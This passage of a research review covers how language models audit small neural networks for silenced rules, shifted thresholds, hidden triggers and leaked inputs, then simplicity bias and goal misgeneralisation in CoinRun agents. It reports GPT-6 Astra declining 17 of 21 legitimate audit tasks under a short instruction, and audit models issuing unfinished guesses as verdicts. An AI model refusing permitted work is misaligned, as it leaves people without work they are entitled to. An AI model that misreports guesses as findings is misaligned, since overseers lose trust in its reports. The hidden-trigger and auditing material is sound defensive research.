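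Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks (95% confidence interval 67 to 97%). It found all 12 silenced rules and all three shifted thresholds, but only one of the three triggers. It also found the silenced jaw rule in the four earlier networks and the four larger ones.

These answers depended on the weights, not just the rules. When Nusrat and Nusrat repeated the task three times without the weights, Opus 5.5 picked the jaw rule each time as the most likely to fail, a natural guess because that rule has two conditions. But it predicted that the network would escalate requests it should have accepted, the opposite of the planted flaw. With the weights, it got the direction right, and it also named the other three rules when those were silenced.

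According to its answers, Opus 5.5 identified which inputs each unit used, worked out where units switched on, and calculated the network's output by hand for a few requests. For the shifted threshold, this was the same calculation as above. Suitable formulas found the same silenced rules and shifted thresholds, but Opus 5.5 chose its own checks. It also found one trigger, while column norms found none. Every silenced rule and shifted threshold was visible in single units, and Nusrat and Nusrat did not test flaws spread across several units.

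#### Testing was faster

Nusrat and Nusrat also had Opus 5.5 test networks without seeing their weights, using at most 150 requests that it designed itself. It tested five networks that had a silenced rule or a shifted threshold and found the flaw in each. It also correctly cleared the one healthy network. Each test took two to three minutes, whereas reading the weights took from several minutes to more than half an hour.

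It found one of the three triggers this way, different from the one it had found in the weights. The window it reported was 4.5 times too wide and met the scoring rule only because the researchers had sampled the trigger's range heavily.

A more systematic search could have done better. With a missing structure, no jaw in the target and nothing else wrong, all three networks failed on at least 96% of requests inside the trigger's range. Increasing the target volume from 80 to 400 cc in 3 cc steps takes about 110 requests, at least one of which falls in that range. But a tester would first have to suspect that the target volume matters, and nothing in the rules links it to a missing structure.

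The fastest method was to write the four rules as a program and compare its decisions with each network's on 399,528 requests. The healthy networks made at most three errors, the networks with triggers made 354 to 473, and the rest made more than 10,000. Checking all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. This method works only when someone can write down the correct behaviour exactly, and then a hospital could use the program instead of the network. The study used networks like these as stand-ins for models whose correct behaviour is harder to specify.

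### Healthy networks and false alarms

The healthy networks gave Opus 5.5 the most trouble. Across five of them, it reached these verdicts:

| Outcome | Networks |
|---|---|
| Cleared without pressure | 2 |
| Cleared when told to give a final answer, but called tentative | 1 |
| False alarm when told to give a final answer | 1 |
| No verdict | 1 |

This is partly because one failing request proves that a network has a flaw, while showing that it has none means covering every kind of request. The experiment's conditions also contributed. The service's safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of the 23 audits of networks with silenced rules or shifted thresholds. One of the two networks that Opus 5.5 did clear took 38 minutes and more output than the first round of audits had allowed.

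False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 networks in 100 have a flaw, and an auditor finds all of them but also raises a false alarm on one in five healthy networks. It would flag 5 flawed networks and 19 healthy ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Five healthy networks are far too few to estimate the real false alarm rate, but Nusrat and Nusrat are right to consider the false alarm result more important for hospitals than the 16 out of 18.

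Across all the audits, Opus 5.5 and the other models made 49 separate claims about where a network went wrong, of which 37 held up, eight were partly right and four were false. In all four false claims, the models blamed the jaw rule in networks where it worked properly. Opus 5.5 made the same guess without the weights. Three of the four came from weight-reading audits that the models had described as unfinished. When a model runs out of room for its calculations, its answer may be the guess it started with, so an auditor shouldn't accept its verdict in that case.

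### What a repair adds to a diagnosis

Repairing a network also tests the diagnosis. If the network has lost the jaw rule, a small edit that restores the rule should correct its decisions on requests that broke only that rule and leave its other decisions unchanged. If the diagnosis is wrong, the edit will probably do damage.

In all 16 networks where Opus 5.5 found the flaw, its edit reduced the error on the affected requests to zero. The median edit changed three of the 433 parameters. Fourteen of the edits turned no correct decisions on the test requests into errors, and the other two turned 2 and 18 into errors. Changing the same number of parameters by the same amounts, but choosing them at random, left an average error of 51% on the affected requests, so simply disturbing the network was not enough to fix the flaw.

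Edits based on wrong diagnoses did damage. For one network with a trigger, Opus 5.5 attributed the flaw to the jaw rule and changed a single parameter. The edit left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. The false alarm on a healthy network led to an edit that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

The edits for the shifted threshold are particularly good evidence because they closely match the supposed mechanism. Opus 5.5 changed only the biases of one to three units, which moved the point where those units switched on. In the example above, raising b from −0.5 to 0 moves that point from 2.5 gray to 0.

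Repairs of a silenced rule are less informative about how the network worked. In each of the four earlier networks, Opus 5.5 rebuilt the jaw rule from three units. Of these 12 units, 11 had been active on fewer than 3% of requests, so Opus 5.5 had added the rule using mostly spare units. The repairs support the claim that the rule was missing, but they don't test claims about the rest of the network.

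#### When a repair proves little

A repair can also succeed without a correct diagnosis. Nusrat and Nusrat fixed all 18 flawed networks, including those with triggers, in seconds by training them further on 200,000 correctly labelled requests. This worked because the new data included the requests that the networks had been getting wrong. With the networks' original training settings, the further training changed 432 or 433 of each network's 433 parameters, so a physicist would have to check the whole network again.

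For a shifted threshold, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote a description that covered only 26% of the failing requests, but its edit corrected all of them. Someone who checked only the edit would have overrated the description.

Fixing one flaw doesn't rule out others either. The four earlier networks also had an unplanned fault that made them overlook 24 to 28% of requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5's repairs of the jaw rule worked, but it didn't mention this other fault in any of the four audits.

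Some repairs worked on the computer that tested them but failed in the usual 16-bit number format, which developers use to run networks faster. The largest number that format can hold is 65,504, and Opus 5.5 wrote weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in that format. In most of these cases, the output became undefined and the network sent every request to automated planning, including all those it should have escalated.

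### Is it the weights or the computing?

The radiotherapy networks were small enough for a language model to work through by hand. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked what happens as networks get larger, and whether a language model that can run calculations needs the weights at all.

Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Each main network took ten clinical facts, such as age and high blood pressure, and ten invented laboratory values as inputs. They planted a relationship between the invented values and risk, so that medical knowledge would not help to find it. For some networks, risk rose once one value passed 6. For others, it rose only when two values were both high. Control networks had no planted relationship.

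GPT-6 Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. It passed if its formula contained the planted effect with the right sign and at least half the right strength. These were the results for networks with a planted relationship:

| Network size | Weights as text, no tools | Calculator, weights available | Calculator, predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 weights | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
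| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The "calculator" tool could only run Python code on the network. With it, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on control networks. Astra did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only predictions.

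Without tools, Astra wrote in its replies that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it calculated the network's slopes at one typical patient and extended them in straight lines. The slopes were correct, but the approach failed because a sum of straight lines contains no interactions and can't represent a risk that rises only when two values are both high. A single Jacobian has the same limitation.

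In two networks with 105 weights each, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, in a way that left the predictions unchanged. Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, so its results at least depended on the function each network computes and not just on the arrangement and signs of the weights.

Liu and Yang conclude that computation matters and access to the weights doesn't. This holds for the relationships they planted, which affect such a large share of patients that almost any reasonable set of queries would reveal them. They did not plant a rare trigger, which queries can easily miss. In that case, the weights might contain evidence that the predictions don't show.

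In the radiotherapy study, testing without weights found every silenced rule and shifted threshold it was tried on, and took less time than weight reading. Both methods found one trigger out of three. The claim that testing did worse than weight reading doesn't match these published results.

#### A biased record of deaths

A second experiment was closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network estimated this group's odds of death at about a fifth of the correct value. The auditor had to find any group whose predicted risk did not fit its other characteristics.

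With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs and got its boundaries almost exactly right. On a network trained on complete records, it raised one false alarm in six runs. A short script that tried every combination of up to three yes/no characteristics, with an optional age limit, also found the group. It took less than a second, though it put the age limit at 70. The script had an advantage because its designers knew what form the bias took.

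Without the calculator, whether Astra attempted the audits and repairs depended heavily on the system instruction. When the instruction was only "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21, mostly because the task had no single correct reference. It attempted all 24 when a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and carry on.

Giving Astra an additive model as a reference in the prompt backfired. In an additive model, each characteristic raises or lowers the risk by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. On the unbiased network, all five runs that answered under these conditions raised a false alarm about patients with a very low laboratory value. They were right that the network departs from an additive model for these patients, but the departure had nothing to do with biased records.

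Repairs were the weakest part. In one version, Liu and Yang told Astra which group was affected and asked it to raise that group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 while leaving everyone else unchanged. A smooth network can't produce such a sharp step. Astra minimized the largest error by adding 0.8 for every patient, which left the group 0.8 too low and everyone else 0.8 too high. A repair therefore needs separate scores for the cases it should change and those it should leave alone.

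### One leaked input among 51

The networks discussed so far use too little of their input. In a side experiment, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) examined the opposite fault, a network that depends too much on one input. Their paper, *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, is mainly about how language models can write networks that predict the properties of materials.

One experiment used 11 networks trained on 51 unnamed inputs. During training, one input contained the right answer plus some noise, a mistake known as a leak. At test time that input contained only noise, so a network that relied on it did badly. Each auditor saw only the weights and had to pick out the leaked input. A random guess would be right once in 51 tries.

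| Method | Leaks found, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Product of the weight tables, keeping signs | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| Largest column norm | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 |

The product of the weight tables did better than column norms, possibly because it includes the later layers. But with only 11 networks, a difference of one or two networks means little. Still, the two strongest language models did about as well as a one-line formula.

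Both the models and the formula succeeded on networks that predicted heat capacity. The models failed on those that predicted stiffness, where a legitimate input had the strongest first-layer weights. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 switched that input off instead, usually with more than 80% confidence. Across all 11 networks, the average share of variance explained on test data fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after Fable's edits and to 0.14 after Opus's. Correct edits would have raised it to 0.57.

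Testers may not be able to do much better using only the weights. A leaked input and a very useful one both get strong weights, but the leak will later contain noise, which a tester can't learn from the weights because it depends on the data. With a few hundred labelled cases from the conditions in which the network will run, a tester could replace each input in turn with its average and measure the error. The error should fall for the leak and rise or stay the same for most other inputs.

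### When a familiar answer fills the gap

A language model can also reach the right answer without learning it from the weights, by recognising the kind of network it has been given. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names.

Three of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, whose photographs show four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. For two of them, Ahmed asked which data set the network had learned, and Opus 5.5 named CIFAR-10 with at least 90% confidence both times. It correctly pointed out that in both networks, seven hidden units had weights of one sign to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in CIFAR-10's standard order, and weights of the opposite sign to the other six outputs.

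Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 still found the split from the weights, at the new positions. But it named the classes from memory, in the standard order, so it mistook the car and the truck for a deer and a horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

Opus 5.5 mistook a network trained on satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, although the network classified 99.57% of test images correctly. Opus 5.5 correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but it decided that output 4 stood for frogs, when it actually stood for trees. It also mistook all three networks trained on pictures of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

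The parts that needed only local arithmetic went much better. Opus 5.5 used a stored running average to work out that Ahmed had stopped some networks after three training steps. This average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after three steps with little new signal it is about 0.9³, or 0.73.

Opus 5.5 reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling those in between, which sometimes misled it. For a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image, where heads and ears would be. Over all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. Showing that a network ignores part of an image requires following every path from that part, not just the paths through a sample of units.

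#### Noticing the inputs that do nothing

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiments with Opus 5.5 and found the same reliance on familiar shapes. One of the tests directly involved ignored inputs.

Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and padded them all to the same size with inputs that were always zero. The first version had eight inputs and four actions, the same as a well-known task called LunarLander. Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, often because of the size alone.

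The second version had ten inputs and five actions. Opus 5.5 was right in all seven attempts in which it mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in the other 21. One successful attempt checked which inputs' weight columns were still exactly at right angles to each other. All the columns started that way, and training doesn't change the columns of blank inputs. By this test, six inputs were in use, which fits a task called Acrobot.

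This is a better test than a small column norm when the starting weights have this structure. It doesn't work for weights drawn independently at random, which are only roughly at right angles.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks as controls, and Opus 5.5 recognised all of them. This is consistent with the difficulty of recognising healthy radiotherapy networks, because a network with random starting weights is easier to recognise than a healthy trained one.

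#### Differences between models

Opus 5.5 and Astra have different results on some of the MIT tasks. In four attempts, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models had been trained to agree with its user, while Opus 5.5 could in all six of Kundu's attempts. Astra named the language that small text models had learned in six of six attempts, but Opus 5.5 answered "English" all 15 times, including for models trained on Python code and Japanese. Kundu trained different networks and gave Opus 5.5 information that Astra may not have had, such as the vocabulary in the first task. Kundu declines to rank Opus 5.5 and Astra.

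Comparisons on identical networks are more useful. In the radiotherapy study, Sonnet 5.5 found and repaired all three flaws it tried, while the older Opus 4.6 reached no verdict on any of four networks. But Opus 4.6 could write only half as much per reply, so the difference may not be due to ability. Liu and Yang found that, with the calculator, three other OpenAI models read large networks as accurately as Astra did. On the biased records, the three models were less precise, and one missed the affected group.

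### Results by type of flaw

All five studies are preprints with small samples. The radiotherapy study had three networks for each type of flaw and audited each one once. Liu and Yang ran most of their conditions three times, and Ahmed ran most of his once. Liu and Yang tested only OpenAI's models, and the other four studies tested only Anthropic's. Claude also helped write the analysis code for both clinical studies. None of the networks was in use, and the clinical ones learned from simulated data.

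The table shows the number of networks for the radiotherapy and materials studies, and the number of runs for the study of simulated patients. The last column covers language models that could query a network but had no access to its weights.

| Flaw | Study | Formula applied to the weights | Language model reading the weights, no tools | Language model querying the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
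| Silenced rule | Nusrat and Nusrat | Column norms: 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Shifted threshold | Nusrat and Nusrat | Column norms: 0 of 3; switch-on point: 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | Nusrat and Nusrat | Column norms: 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| None (correctly cleared) | Nusrat and Nusrat | – | 2 of 5, without pressure | 1 of 1 |
| Planted relationship, 3,457 weights | Liu and Yang | – | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6, with a calculator |
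| Biased records | Liu and Yang | – | 2 of 3, with the longer instruction | 3 of 3, with a calculator |
| Leaked input | Alvi and Arróyave | Column norm: 4 of 11; product of tables: 6 of 11 | 1 to 6 of 11, depending on the model | – |

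## What an ignored input says about the model

Suppose one of these checks shows that a fire alarm's network ignores temperature. Whether that is a problem depends a good deal on why it happened. There are at least four possible causes:

- Temperature never varied in training, perhaps because every reading came from a cold store at 4 °C.
- Every fire in the training data gave off both smoke and heat, so smoke alone was enough to get the examples right. This is a confound.
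- The alarm's job doesn't involve temperature, because its owners only want to know about smoke.
- Some fires in the training data gave off heat without smoke, but a smoke rule was easier to learn and training settled on it.

The weights can look similar in all four cases, so it helps to examine the training data. If temperature has a standard deviation of zero, it never varied. If it did vary, the useful examples to check are those where smoke and temperature point to different answers. If there are none, the network could fit the data without learning both cues. If there are some and the network gets them right using smoke, the task probably doesn't need temperature. If it gets them wrong, training either was biased toward the smoke rule or stopped too early, which may be what happened to the Whac-A-Mole network that used only six of the nine holes.

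When the training data is unavailable, researchers can train a new network on readings in which smoke and temperature vary independently. If the new network uses temperature and makes fewer errors on such readings than the old one, the task needs temperature and the old network did not learn to use it.

When two cues are confounded in the training data, a network can ignore one of them. Which one it ignores depends on which is easier to learn.

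### Why the easier cue tends to win

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets with several cues, each of which was enough to give the right answer. They defined a cue's simplicity by how many cut-off points a rule needs if it uses only that cue. The simplest kind needs one, because positive values mean yes and negative values mean no. A "5-slab" cue needs four, because yes and no alternate over five bands of values.

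One data set had one simple cue and 49 five-slab cues. The researchers rotated the data at random, so each network input was a blend of all 50 cues. Column norms would therefore not have shown which cues a network used.

A resampling test scrambled first the simple cue and then the other 49 cues together, and measured how well the network's scores still separated yes from no. On the scale used, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

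Scrambling the simple cue reduced the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 complex cues left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the network's outputs. A wide network with 249 complex cues and one simple cue gave the same result. But when the researchers removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex cues and got every answer right, so neither the amount of data nor the type of network had prevented them from learning those cues.

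Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks classified all the test images correctly. Scrambling the photographs didn't change their accuracy, but scrambling the digits reduced it to chance. The networks ignored the photographs even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

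A further experiment shows that a network can ignore better cues than the one it uses. The simple cue was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a rule using only that cue could be right at most 95% of the time. The other 49 cues were 7-slabs, and each predicted the answer perfectly. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% once the researchers scrambled the simple cue. The networks needed the 7-slabs to score above 95%, but they didn't learn them despite having more than enough training data to do so.

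Shah and colleagues also prove a result for networks with one hidden layer and d inputs. One input is a simple cue, one is a 3-slab cue, and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple cue are larger than those on the 3-slab cue by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs. The 3-slab weights stay close to their starting size. There was no rotation in this case, so column norms would show that the network neglects the 3-slab cue.

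One explanation is *gradient starvation*, which *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) credits to Pezeshki and colleagues. With the usual measure of error for yes/no questions, the error signal from an example is

1 / (1 + e^m),

where m is the network's score in favour of the right answer. At the start m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once the easy cue has raised m to 5, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. Every other cue then gets almost no push from that example, however useful it might be elsewhere.

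This explanation must be incomplete, because in the experiment with the noisy cue, a tenth of the examples should have kept producing errors. The networks got 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples right, more than the noisy cue allows, so they seem to have memorised the exceptions instead of learning the 7-slabs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* also cites a calculation by Chiang and colleagues showing that, in one of Shah's examples, the weight settings for the simple solution fill about a million times more volume than those for the complex one. Even a random search would therefore nearly always find the simple solution first.

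### What later work confirmed and limited

The digit result has held up. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the data set to ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and the network's answers on test images matched the digit about 99% of the time. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) made the theory for small networks more rigorous.

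Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined the weights of a network trained on the original two-class version. The two strongest directions in its first layer were digit detectors, with little signal in the half that receives the photograph. Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same data, each time blocking the strongest directions that earlier networks had used. Later networks depended on the photographs, and swapping cars for trucks made them wrong more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the first network could have learned the photographs but an easier cue prevented it. The same method brought no clear benefit in larger image networks.

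However, Shah and colleagues' images had no exceptions. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on similar images in which the digit matched the photograph 100%, 99% or 95% of the time. When the match was perfect, the networks got every image wrong in at least one group where the two disagreed. When 1% or 5% of the images were exceptions, a simple classifier trained on the last layer's activations could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without digits.

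They found something similar with Waterbirds, a data set of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. These are the accuracies for whichever group of test images a network did worst on:

| Training images with the expected background | Test images with mixed backgrounds | Same birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

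With the background gone, the network in the bottom row recognises birds about as well as the others do. The bird therefore does affect its output, but the background usually outweighs it, so the network looks as if it ignores the bird. These networks had learned from a large collection of photographs before they were trained on Waterbirds, which probably helped them recognise birds.

Retraining only the last layer on balanced images can often correct the weighting. It works less well when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the alternative. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), this retraining raised accuracy on digit-and-photograph images from 49% to 68%, compared with a baseline of 88%. Some of the information about the photographs may never have reached the last layer.

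#### How much data it takes to switch

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for which cue a network will use. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. For a rule that takes L bits to write down and leaves D extra bits of error per example, the total over N examples is

L + N · D.

A complex rule has a larger L but may have a smaller D. It becomes the cheaper choice when

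N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose a colour rule takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per example unexplained, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The switch from colour to shape comes at 4,800/0.2 = 24,000 examples. If both rules fit the training data perfectly, the denominator is zero and no amount of data causes a switch. This would explain why a few exceptions made such a difference to Kirichenko and colleagues' networks.

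Marty and colleagues tested the formula on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually from one cue to the other. The theory applies best to cues that a network can use separately, but many real cues overlap.

More data didn't always lead to better rules. When the watermarks were complicated but predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. A network may therefore ignore a misleading input only because it hasn't seen enough examples to learn to use it.

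### Where the failures fall

When a network ignores an input it needs, the errors fall on cases where that input alone should decide the answer. If such cases make up 2% of use, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, so an otherwise perfect network would still score 98%.

A network that ignores an input can have the same overall score as one that makes random errors on 2% of cases. Random errors give everyone a small chance of a wrong answer, whereas an ignored input may give the same people a wrong answer every time. For example, the radiotherapy networks with a silenced jaw rule failed on every request that broke only that rule.

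Waterbirds has the same structure. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images, or 5%, show a bird against the unexpected background. A model that uses only the background would get all 240 wrong and still score 95% on similar data.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model's preference for simple rules can make it perform worse on some groups than others, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut. This happens because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

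Ignoring an input can also be harmless. The Breakout network, for example, plays well without using the bricks. Sometimes developers even want a network to ignore part of its input. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. A network that ignored the tokens would have been better.

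Ignoring an input causes errors only if the model is used on cases where changing that input, with everything else the same, should change the answer.

### Conclusions that don't follow

A model that ignores an input can still depend on what that input measures, because another input may be correlated with it. Suppose a hiring model receives sex and height but ignores sex. Men average 176 cm and women 163 cm, and heights in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm. If the model accepts everyone taller than 169.5 cm, it accepts 82% of men and 18% of women, even though changing the recorded sex never changes its decision.

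The resampling test still correctly shows that the model doesn't use the sex column. Comparing the acceptance rates of men and women, or training a probe to predict sex from the model's output, can show whether its decisions depend on sex indirectly. Deleting the column would change nothing, and deleting height as well might leave other stand-ins for sex, such as shoe size.

A model that ignores an input over one range of values may use it over another, as the toy alarm with an extra unit did with the hour. A model's users should therefore repeat the test if the data move outside the original range.

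Further training can also make a network use an input it had ignored. In the toy alarm, if a small update changes h3's outgoing weight from −1 to −0.9, the temperature units h2 and h3 no longer cancel and together add 0.3x2 to the output. In a hot room where x2 = 1, this lowers the smoke threshold from 0.625 to 0.5875. In larger networks, retraining the last layer can have a much bigger effect, as it did for the bird classifiers. The reverse can also happen, since *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks keep features for a shortcut even after they have learned the intended cue well.

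A network that passes an inspection of its weights may still have a hidden trigger, unless the inspection amounts to a proof covering every possible input.

### The agent that ran past the coin

People often want to infer a goal from what a system ignores, especially if the system acts on its own. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end, which is the only reward.

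In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but usually went past the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than the reward.

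The problem arose because the coin had always been at the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere.

#### Did it ignore the coin completely?

An agent that can't see the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar gap, with a standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

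A more direct test would show the agent the same scene with the coin in different places and count how often its next move changes. This resampling test would distinguish a weak response to the coin from greater skill at surviving.

#### Right, or to the wall?

Knowing that the agent ignores the coin isn't enough to know what it does instead. It might be moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Both rules produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall.

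The model also has a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. Over 950 images, the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the prediction peaked just before the agent passed through it. So the two parts of the model had learned different substitutes for the coin, and someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

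*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to test a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would behave differently once that outcome was guaranteed. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it kept heading for the end of the level, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. The definition helps rule out one goal, but finding out what the agent was pursuing still requires experiments like the permeable wall.

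#### Looking inside game-playing agents

Interpretability researchers have studied CoinRun agents since at least 2020, often by mapping which parts of the screen most affect the output. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies several such methods to five CoinRun agents. In ordinary levels, the coin is next to the wall, so a map that highlights the area around both can't show which one affects the output.

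Langosco and colleagues' map of the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. The coin's presence had no discernible effect on the critic's average prediction, but a reader of the map might have thought it had some. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Atrey and colleagues, who argue that such maps need to be checked by changing the scene.

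That study also corrected an earlier description of a maze agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, suggesting that it preferred colour to shape. The later study varied the training and found that some agents seemed to prefer shape, but that this depended on which colour channel they had learned to use. Yellow is strong in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line with either, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the red channel can still detect a red line, which makes it look as if it prefers shape, while one that relies on the green channel can't.

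A network may also detect an object that its agent walks past. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels in one layer that track the goal, a piece of cheese. The researchers intervened in that layer with one vector for the cheese and another for the top-right corner. If such an agent heads for the corner, its activations may still encode the cheese's position.

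### Is it "just a detector"?

The phrase is easiest to justify for the networks trained on digits and photographs. They scored perfectly on a task that appeared to involve telling cars from trucks, but the photographs had no effect on their answers. If we assume the networks tell zeros from ones, we can predict their answers when the digit and vehicle disagree, whereas assuming they recognise vehicles leads to the opposite prediction. Calling them vehicle classifiers would mislead anyone who planned to use them on photographs alone.

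The term "narrow detector" is less accurate when a model ignores one object but uses much of the rest of its input. The CoinRun agent had to respond to enemies and obstacles in levels that varied widely, and it kept doing so after the coin's position changed. Langosco and colleagues showed that "move right" describes the agent's direction better than "get the coin". They did not show that any short rule reproduces its individual jumps, which calling it a narrow detector would require.

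They also have a test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path is under two mixtures of policies, one of policies that seek some target and one of arbitrary policies with no target. In a small grid world, they tried it on a policy that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point.

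By this measure, a policy can ignore the goal's actual position and still be goal-directed. But the test needs a list of possible goals in advance, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't show whether a policy is simple, because "walk to the top-right corner" is both a goal and a short rule.

Good performance doesn't count against calling a network "just a detector", since the Breakout network plays well by a rule that fits in three lines. But "just" is misleading in that case because it suggests that something is missing. The phrase would be wrong for the bird classifiers for a different reason. They can look like little more than water detectors on mixed backgrounds, but they identify the birds about 94% of the time on plain grey.
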